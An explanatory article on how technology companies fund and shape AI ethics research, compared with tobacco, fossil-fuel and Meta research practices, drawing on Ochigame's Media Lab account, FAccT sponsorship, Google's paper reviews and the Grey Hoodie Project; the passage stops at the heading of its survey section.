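# Industry influence on AI ethics and safety research, and the comparison with Big Tobacco

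## What internal documents showed about tobacco, oil and social media companies

Technology companies pay for much of the academic research on artificial intelligence (AI), including research on whether it does harm. Some of this is AI ethics research, which studies social effects such as bias, surveillance and accountability, and some is AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Critics have compared the companies' role in this research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The two best-known statements of this criticism are Rodrigo Ochigame's article "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'" (2019) and Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's paper *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which takes the tobacco history as its model. Historians know that history unusually well because lawsuits forced cigarette makers to open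 their files. Courts have since opened some files from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. A chemist with a grant from a pesticide maker has one even if she would have written the same paper without the money. Academic capture, a more serious charge, means that an industry shapes what researchers study and conclude about it. A grant record is enough to establish a conflict of interest, but establishing capture requires knowing what researchers would have done without the industry's influence, and usually nobody knows that. Internal documents help because they at least show what a company wanted in return for its money.

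A company has ordinary reasons to study its own product, since it knows the product best and wants to find faults before its customers do. It also has a reason to steer the evidence. Regulation usually waits until someone has noticed a possible harm, researchers have shown that the product causes it, and others have found a remedy at an acceptable cost. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can interfere at each of these steps, and it profits from delay while the product stays on sale. The company could produce the studies in its own laboratory, but the public trusts academic researchers more.

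### Tobacco

In 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported producing tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' backs. That December the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and sought help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said they did not believe their products were injurious and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

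Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Little had believed that heredity mattered most in cancer long before any cigarette company hired him. Under him, a board of outside scientists awarded most of the grants. Much of the work they funded was respectable, but it dealt far more often with basic questions about how cancer arises and with other possible causes of disease than with whether cigarettes were to blame. Meanwhile, company spokesmen could tell the public that the industry was paying for research and that the question was still open.

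Some grants bypassed the board. From the 1960s, the companies' lawyers ran separate "special projects" and picked researchers who might be useful in court or before Congress. In a 1995 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Lisa Bero and colleagues used the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to trace the lawyers' role. Someone at the same company had written "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

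By the 1980s the argument had moved on to second-hand smoke. Philip Morris, working through the law firm Covington & Burling, recruited scientists in several countries as consultants on the subject. In Europe it called the project Whitecoat. Philip Morris described its plans to other firms in February 1988, and a British American Tobacco employee took notes. Recruiters would ask scientists whether they were interested in indoor air quality, leave tobacco out of the first conversation, and then weed out the obvious anti-smokers. The purpose, according to the notes, was to "keep the controversy alive".

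An outsider could not have worked out the Council for Tobacco Research's role in the tobacco companies' deception from its grant lists. In 1994 an anonymous sender delivered thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson papers to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. A lawsuit by the state of Minnesota, settled in May 1998, made millions more pages public. That November the companies closed the council under a settlement with 46 states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public and that the council had been part of the scheme.

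Governments have since applied this lesson to policymaking. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, a treaty in force since 2005, requires member states to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's commercial interests. It does not prohibit universities from taking tobacco grants, though many universities and funders now refuse them.

### How money bends a literature without fraud

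Neither Little's appointment nor the Whitecoat recruiting depended on a scientist lying. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who include biologists and a philosopher of science, describe several ways an industry can skew research while everyone involved is honest, or at least follows the rules.

The simplest tactic is to bury results. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, and they kept it secret. A related tactic is to publish only favorable results. Meta's researchers have published findings that Facebook helps people through grief and brings voters to the polls. These may well be true, but outsiders don't know which studies went unpublished. In one paper, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that hate speech had peaked during the protests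 of 2020 and then declined on every platform, so some fall was likely anyway. They know of no published Facebook study of a remedy that failed.

Researchers can also bias a result through a study's design, for example by choosing the threshold for calling a result statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Meta researchers used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a paper on benefits to well-being, and the conventional one (p < 0.05) when they credited Facebook with raising turnout. In the company's collaborations with academics on the 2020 US election, the researchers applied a stricter rule that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. In one of those studies, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The raw p-value was 0.015, but the corrected figure was 0.076, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Correcting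 was good practice. The criticism applies only to the papers on benefits, where laxer rules made a favorable result easier to get.

Industrial distraction means funding sound research on other causes of a harm, which draws attention away from the product. Coca-Cola paid for work on sedentary living and obesity, and cigarette companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in studies of "nudges", the labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated some of these studies, which put the burden on users and do not address the platform's design. The comparison is plausible but hard to prove, since a company that sincerely wanted less misinformation would test labels too.

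Industrial selection is the hardest of these to detect. A company funds researchers whose honest views or methods already suit it, which helps them prosper over other researchers. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described this mechanism in 2017, using heart medicine as their main example. Drug companies had backed cardiologists who judged drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a large trial later found that some of those drugs raised the death rate.

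Suppose that a product is harmful and that 100 researchers each publish one study of it a year. Fifty run one-week experiments, which detect the harm 20% of the time. The other fifty follow users for years and detect it 80% of the time. The manufacturer then gives grants to everyone who runs one-week experiments, which lets each of them publish three studies a year. Universities hire people with grants and long publication lists, so over time the number of researchers running one-week experiments rises to 75, and the number following users for years falls to 25.

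| Invented example | One-week studies (finding harm) | Long studies (finding harm) | Share of all studies finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 50 (10) | 50 (40) | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| After the grants | 150 (30) | 50 (40) | 70 of 200, or 35% |
| After years of hiring | 225 (45) | 25 (20) | 65 of 250, or 26% |

Nobody in this story changed a conclusion, and the product is as harmful in the last row as in the first. But a reader who counts studies would think the evidence of harm had weakened. The totals would be the same even if every author declared every grant.

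The same example shows how a funding effect, the measured difference between the conclusions of industry-funded and independent studies of one question, can be mistaken for evidence of bribery. The funded researchers have not been bribed, yet they find harm 20% of the time, compared with 80% for the researchers who run long studies.

The best-known study of how tobacco industry ties relate to research conclusions is by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, published in *JAMA* in 1998. They collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking and recorded each one's conclusion and whether its authors had ties to the industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). When Barnes and Bero accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, an industry tie was the only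 factor that still predicted the conclusion. The odds ratio was 88, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, so the size of the association is uncertain, though its direction is clear. The study cannot show whether money swayed the authors or the companies chose authors who already agreed, which would take evidence like the Whitecoat notes to establish.

### Oil and gas

Scientists at Exxon were forecasting global warming by the late 1970s. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed. They found that 63 to 83% of the projections Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, depending on the test. On average, the scientists projected about 0.2°C of warming per decade.

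Exxon's scientists published much of their climate research in journals, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues oversimplify when they treat it, alongside asbestos, as a case of burying. In 2017 Supran and Oreskes sorted the company's documents by type. About four in five of the scientific papers, and about the same share of the internal documents, accepted that people were warming the climate. Only 12% of its "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in newspapers, did so, and 81% expressed doubt. Specialists could read the findings in journals while the company paid to cast doubt on them in newspapers. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public.

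The evidence on university research is statistical. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp (2022), in *Nature Climate Change*, used software to score the tone of 1,706 reports from energy centres at 26 universities, about 1.17 million sentences in all. Centres that drew much of their funding from fossil-fuel companies wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres less dependent on that money were more neutral about gas and favoured solar and hydro power. This is weaker evidence than the tobacco reviews supply, because a favourable tone doesn't show that a report's conclusions are false, and a gas company may give to a centre that already likes gas.

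Universities have treated the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries differently. Urai (2026), in *Academic collaborations and public health*, compares the two using the Dutch experience. Many academics, like the World Health Organization, accept that the tobacco industry has an "irreconcilable conflict" with public health, yet many universities defend working with fossil-fuel companies on projects that serve the energy transition. This distinction has some merit because an oil company has engineers and capital that could help replace oil, whereas a cigarette company has little that medicine needs. But it justifies only projects that do serve the transition, and the sponsor often has a say in which ones qualify. Natural gas projects are especially difficult to classify because supporters describe gas as a bridge to cleaner energy.

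### Meta

Meta's internal documents became public through litigation, as the cigarette makers' had. School districts, states and families have sued Meta and other platforms over harm to young users. In March 2026 juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico found Meta liable in two cases, according to *The Case Against Social Media* on After Babel, the site of Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who has done most to popularise the case against the platforms. By September Meta had agreed to a $17 billion settlement and promised changes including daily time limits and a block on notifications during the school day, according to *3 things districts need to know* (Arundel, 2026).

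The clearest case of research that Meta stopped is Project Mercury. In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook and Instagram. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a filing by lawyers for the school districts that quotes internal Meta documents. In those documents, staff recorded that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco industry "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

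The rest is what the plaintiffs allege. They say that Meta called off further work because the result was unwelcome, dismissed the result internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative", and later told Congress that it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherrypicked quotes and misinformed opinions". When Horwitz wrote, the documents were still under seal and Meta opposed releasing them, so readers could see only the lines that the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen.

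Stone's explanation is possible, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may report feeling better because they have read that it is bad for them. But outside economists ran a similar experiment and published it in 2020. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections and found a small improvement in well-being. A flaw of this kind is a reason to publish with a caveat or run a better study, and according to the plaintiffs Meta did neither. Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta must give DC docs on instructions to researchers about reporting findings* that the District of Columbia Court of Appeals ordered Meta in July 2026 to hand over four documents with such instructions. These documents may settle what Meta's researchers were free to write.

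In October 2026 more internal Meta documents became public, including notes of a 2023 meeting about Haidt. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta staff had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him. *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* (Auerbach, 2026) quotes a line that the notes appear to attribute to Curtiss Cobb, then a vice president of research: "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" Auerbach adds that the people in the discussion belonged to a research team and were not Meta's top leadership. The line is evidence of intent to manipulate a scientific debate, but also that someone well placed to know thought academics in this field could not be co-opted.

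In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, Cailin O'Connor (2026), a philosopher of science and one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, also reports from the papers that Meta's lawyers kept its researchers from studying young people's mental health on its platforms. One researcher asked whether "legal" would approve a study that covered only positive outcomes. Staff also planned to propose a study of social media and youth mental health to the US National Academies of Sciences, to "get credit" for it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, they planned to go to another group and make sure its study left out Meta's product features. O'Connor is a committed critic, but the phrases she quotes are Meta's own, and a plan to keep the product out of a study of its effects is close to what the cigarette companies did with cancer research. However, these were plans, and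 her post contains no evidence that the National Academies agreed to them.

The people Meta supposedly wanted to enlist say they heard nothing about it. One participant in the meeting hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece". In *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) takes this to mean the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt or his work, and he called the revelation "absolutely horrible".

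Candice Odgers, a psychologist who had criticised Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, came under suspicion after the London *Times* published an article that she read as suggesting Meta had paid her. Heer found no direct reference to her in the notes. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2026) writes that Meta does not fund her research and never approached her to shape what she says. She bases her view on her 25 years of work and on a National Academies report, whose expert committee found "small effects and weak associations" between social media and health. If that report came out of the study Meta hoped to shape, her opponents will ask who framed its questions, which she cannot answer for. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) says that many of the scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of Meta's plan, and that people have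 repeatedly accused her, too, of being a corporate shill.

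## Ochigame's account of the MIT Media Lab and the Partnership on AI

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, in director Joichi Ito's AI ethics group. Ochigame stopped working there on 15 August 2019, immediately after Ito apologised for taking money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame drew on this experience in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), published by The Intercept, which quotes the group's emails and recounts private meetings.

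Ochigame argues that the talk of "ethical AI", which Ito did much to spread, served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies. Critics call this "ethics washing", the use of ethics talk or support for ethics research to look responsible and avoid binding rules. In September 2018, for instance, the public learned that IBM had secretly worked with the New York police on facial recognition, and IBM announced a software tool for finding bias in AI systems.

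Ochigame describes three ways a government can respond to a new technology. It can pass no law and leave companies to follow their own voluntary principles. It can require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, such as tests for bias. Or it can restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to support the first two because they can keep selling the technology.

In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Such tests check whether a system recognises some faces less accurately than others, but don't address whether the police should have it at all. Ochigame adds that a large company may prefer a mild law to none, because it can afford the staff to comply. This explains the companies' position well, but someone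 who sincerely thought the technology useful would take the same position, so the position alone doesn't show their motive.

### California's bail law

Ochigame's main evidence concerns S.B. 10, a law that California passed in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk scores. As the digital rights group EFF explained, each county would have to rate every person arrested as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, had to address bias in the scoring tools.

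Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a forum for companies, universities and charities. The Media Lab was a member. The Partnership said it was not a lobbying organisation, but in November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation".

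The draft set out minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, such as representative data, training for users and checks after deployment. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that no such requirements could fix the tools, because they learn from records of arrests and convictions, which poorly reflect what people actually do. If people in two neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but the police patrol one twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there, a tool that learns from arrests will rate that neighbourhood's residents as riskier, and judges will jail more of them before trial. Collecting more data would only measure the difference in arrests more precisely.

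One colleague warned Ito that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by treating its faults as technical. Another wrote, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." The group urged Ito to leave the Partnership, and Ochigame proposed that he do so publicly and form a rival alliance.

Ito shared their complaint. David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, had suggested to him that search and social media companies regulate themselves. Ito, who was describing Siegel as a "potential funder" at the time, replied that people in the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that work badly, such as bail scores. In January 2019 he met Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. According to Ochigame, the two discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said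 they had started with better intentions. The lab still stayed in the Partnership.

The Partnership's staff did revise the text, noting in the final version that "many experts" thought nobody should go to jail on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a meek concession and an easy one, since none of the Partnership's major companies sold pretrial risk tools.

The final text was more critical than that description suggests. The Partnership's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (2019) describes "serious shortcomings" in the tools, above all in decisions about pretrial detention. Between 30 and 40 member organisations contributed, though the Partnership on AI said that the text did not represent any one member's views. But Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that promotes pretrial risk assessment, agreed with the report's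 principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). This lends some weight to Ochigame's worry, because a list of requirements can suit people who want to keep using a tool as well as people who doubt that it will ever meet them.

Groups with no stake in the companies faced a similar difficulty. The law had already passed, so anyone who wrote to the Judicial Council had to discuss rules for tools they might have preferred to abolish. Human Rights Watch (2018) had opposed S.B. 10, partly because of the risk scores, but still sent recommendations on the rules. Upturn's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), written with a coalition of civil rights groups, asked for substantial changes. It also cited a statement that, in Upturn's summary, opposed any use of such tools. A request for safeguards is therefore not in itself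 evidence of capture. Ochigame's colleagues thought the Partnership's draft lacked the case against the tools.

The AI Now Institute at New York University was a member of Upturn's coalition, and Ochigame lists it among the institutes funded by Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. AI Now joined the critics of risk scores despite this funding, although its funders had little to lose from such criticism.

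S.B. 10 never took effect, because California's voters rejected it in November 2020. The state's courts still use pretrial risk tools. A 2019 law requires that each tool be validated at least every three years and that the Judicial Council of California publish data on possible bias. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the council opposed a bill that it said would take the tools away. California thus adopted the technical adjustments that Ochigame associates with the technology lobby, but the big technology companies did not sell these tools, and the courts themselves were defending them.

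### The Partnership and facial recognition

Facial recognition is a better test of the Partnership's independence, since all its founding companies had a business interest in it. In 2020 the Partnership published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Its members included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and EFF, which had led or supported campaigns for bans, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology.

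Access Now, a human rights organisation that wanted a ban, resigned that October after about a year as a member. When it joined, it had warned that ethics was "not sufficient" as a policy tool without binding safeguards. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also acknowledged useful conversations and a disagreement about aims, since it wanted prohibitions and other members did not.

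Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would do most good. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a competition to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos) as evidence of progress. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced companies but declined to name them, so outsiders could not check this.

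The Partnership therefore criticised a product that its founders did not sell but took no side on facial recognition, which they did sell. That fits Ochigame's account, but it is only two cases. An organisation that seeks agreement between the ACLU and Amazon would probably have stayed silent on facial recognition whoever funded it. Either way, if members must agree before the Partnership takes a position, the companies can block any call for a ban without having to argue against it.

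The Abdallas compare the Partnership with the tobacco companies' research council. According to VentureBeat, they argue that charities and human rights groups lend the technology companies legitimacy by taking part. Ochigame's colleagues had made the same argument in their emails.

### Who paid for the research

Ito paid for many AI ethics projects from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a $27 million programme that the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center anchored from 2017. Most of its money came from individuals and foundations. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, each pledged $10 million, and the Knight Foundation pledged $5 million. The fund still had ties to companies through Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and its first director, who had led Google's public policy work on AI.

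This money weakens the idea that five companies bought the group's opinions, though it was hardly neutral. Ochigame made a similar point to Ito at the time, arguing that the lab could take a bold position because it had tens of millions from foundations and individuals. The emails suggest that the prospect of future money and access mattered more than the grants the lab already had. As the article discloses, Omidyar also funds The Intercept, so he was funding both the programme and the publication that attacked it.

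The fund also helped create the leading academic conference on the subject, now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored it. The Abdallas found that the conference had received money from Big Tech, the largest technology companies, every year up to 2020.

*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), which the conference commissioned, reports that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022. This covered nearly half of the conference's costs, and 71% of it came from companies. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate, a foundation that Omidyar set up, gave $75,000 each. The steering committee had voted to refuse Google and Meta that year, yet it accepted DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes would punish only companies recently in the news.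 They also warned against treating foundations as independent, since many are funded by technology fortunes and invest in technology companies.

Meta has since resumed funding the conference. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) lists it among that year's funders, along with Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and all their money goes into one general fund. If two members of the steering committee object to a sponsor, the committee votes. For $75,000 a sponsor gets public thanks, its logo at the venue, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. The policy says that accepting an organisation's money does not imply endorsing it. Barocas and Hildebrandt had proposed that no sponsor supply more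 than 20% of the sponsorship money and that industry ideally supply less than other sources combined, but the policy contains neither limit.

These rules restrict what companies can do as sponsors, but company employees also help to run the conference. In 2023, 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored it, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas, who works at Microsoft Research, declared a conflict of interest. One of the four program chairs FAccT lists for 2026 works at Google. Their involvement may well make the conference more useful to engineers, but it also means that a ban on influence by sponsors addresses only part of the problem.

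*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) describes a 2021 paper on an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University checked the software against a guideline in American employment law. To pass, a tool must select every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group it selects most often. If half of the male applicants get through, for instance, at least 40% of the women must as well. The software passed. Pymetrics had paid the researchers and set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including the chief executive. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited".

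The paper disclosed all this, and Young and colleagues concede that an independent audit might have reached the same conclusion. They doubt the paper would have appeared if the software had failed, but this is a guess, and the Northeastern researchers said they had complete independence. The objection to the audit's scope is stronger, because the audit answered a narrow technical question and Pymetrics could then use the conference's approval to reassure customers about a much broader one. One of the academic authors was also on the conference's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

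### Whether a lobby created the field

Ochigame goes further and calls AI ethics "a field conjured by a corporate lobby". The emails about S.B. 10 are good evidence about one statement by one organisation, but they cannot support a claim about a whole field, and the dates are evidence against it. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, trace the FAccT conference to workshops that began in 2014, two years before the Partnership and three before the fund. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white ones. No technology company had commissioned the story, and it led many computer scientists to take up the subject.

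Ochigame grants that papers on fairness came earlier. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues at Microsoft published a paper that arguably founded the mathematical study of fair algorithms. Dwork told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long troubled her. Her managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes that her intentions were honest. If so, this is close to industrial selection, since Microsoft backed an interest that she already had. Ochigame's evidence fits the claim that companies enlarged and steered the field much better than the stronger claim that they invented it.

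Ochigame also says that some of the research is "useful and nuanced", but that most of the well-funded work favours adjusting technologies over restricting them. That may be right, but the article gives no count of papers or grants to support it.

FAccT has published harsh criticism of its own sponsors, including the paper by Young and colleagues. They answer that critics who take part lend their credibility to the rest of the conference. This is plausible, but if criticism helps the sponsors as much as silence does, the presence of critics can't be evidence against capture.

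*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to quantify the problem. It appeared at the same conference in 2026, when one of its authors was also a general chair. The paper lists 27 ways in which companies bend regulation or public debate, including ethics washing, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. Its subject is much wider than research, and the most frequent categories included breaking existing laws and interpreting them in self-serving ways.

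The 249 instances do not show how common capture is, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure. They drew 25 of the articles from a collection that researchers had compiled on this kind of influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation, mostly from the months around three international AI summits, and 11 of those reports contained no capture. The labelling also required a good deal of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen identical labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35.

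## The Grey Hoodie Project: its argument, its survey and later counts

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared the tobacco industry's dealings with universities to those of Big Tech, defined as 14 companies including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI. Its title plays on Philip Morris's Whitecoat project. Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. They worked mostly from public records and tried to describe a whole field, whereas Ochigame wrote about emails and meetings at one laboratory.

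The brothers take from the tobacco history four aims a company may have when it pays for academic research: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence what scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics it can use. They then look for each aim in the technology industry.

Companies often use research to look responsible. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the tobacco companies' research council had supported. Google publicises how many papers on responsible AI its researchers release, which was more than 200 in 2020. But a company that cared a great deal about harm would also release many papers, so the number is weak evidence of motive.

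Abdalla and Abdalla's example of influence on universities is the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry. Its faculty has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Abdalla and Abdalla say the institute has kept largely quiet about ethical problems that its funders cause, although some of the best-known fairness researchers work there. They concede that the funders may not be the reason, and an institute might well stay out of such disputes whoever paid for it.

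The evidence about useful academics is stronger because some of it comes from inside Google. The company had said that policy influence played no part in its academic collaborations, but a former member of its policy staff described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that in October 2020 a leaked document showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" against the European Commission's plans for more competition in digital advertising. Google's plan concerned competition policy, not AI ethics, but it shows that the company saw some academics as people it could call on for political support.

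The brothers' main example of influence on what scientists study is an instruction at Google to "strike a positive tone".

### Google's review of its researchers' papers

In December 2020 the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described a review of "sensitive topics" that Google had introduced that year. As part of the review, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or categories of race and gender. The list had dozens of topics, including the oil industry, China and bias in Google's own services.

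Abdalla and Abdalla write that Google gave the instruction about tone to "its scientists", but it came from one senior manager and went only to the researchers working on one paper, about systems that recommend videos and other content. The manager added that this did not mean they should "hide from the real challenges". The changes to the paper are more troubling than the instruction. In a draft, the researchers had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed every reference to Google's products.

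Google's reviewers asked for changes to at least two other papers. One reported that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) lists some of them. The lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and required the authors to delete the finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it had no issue with the topic but that the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately. This might explain why the lawyers removed the word "breach", but not why they changed "concerns", which is not a legal term.

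Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company in December 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on the harms of AI that generates language. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the executive in charge, said the paper dwelled on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. He later told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru defended the citation. Even if Dean was right about the number, it could be corrected without retracting the paper. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her. Google fired Mitchell two months later for moving files outside the company, which she said she did to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through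 the sensitive-topics review, so her case is weaker evidence about that policy than Carlini's.

Dean admitted to staff in February 2021 that the review "is and was confusing", and Google promised a new procedure under which most papers would need no extra vetting. But in April 2025, seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told the *Financial Times* that vetting of papers had become tougher, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the same report on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo seems meant more to keep ideas from competitors than to hide harms, though it would delay news of both.

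In November 2026, DeepMind staff in London were protesting against contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that the clause's purpose, even if no court would enforce it, was "to basically intimidate people". Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

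In all these cases, a company was controlling its own employees, who expect less freedom than professors do. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that companies may vet their grants to university researchers in a similar way, but they give no example. Google's review does affect academics who write papers with its staff. Google also cites the number of papers it publishes as evidence of responsibility, but that evidence is weaker because its lawyers and publicists helped decide what some of those papers said.

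### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money changes research whatever the funder intends, because researchers adjust their projects to attract grants and absorb the outlook of the companies they deal with. They do not claim that technology companies intend to influence academia. They say they cannot prove it, since in 2021 no lawsuit had yet produced internal documents like the tobacco companies'. They also think the vast majority of academic work comes from well-intentioned people. Some of their language goes further, as when they say the title refers to "the buying out of technical academics".

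The Grey Hoodie Project gives two reasons for choosing tobacco as its comparison. Historians have documented the tobacco industry's methods thoroughly, so researchers can use that record to learn what to look for. The brothers also wanted to make use of people's "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. When they first discussed the paper with colleagues, many were defensive and could not see how funding would sway research. They were more willing to consider the possibility when the brothers mentioned tobacco. This may have been effective, but disgust can also make readers accept weaker evidence.

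The brothers call the analogy imperfect. Most people think that technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to show that smoking killed someone than that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy. Technology companies also often sell tools, such as facial recognition, that others use to cause harm. Scientists could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but much critical work on AI needs systems that companies protect as trade secrets. A researcher who refuses all contact with the companies may therefore be unable to do the study.

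### The survey

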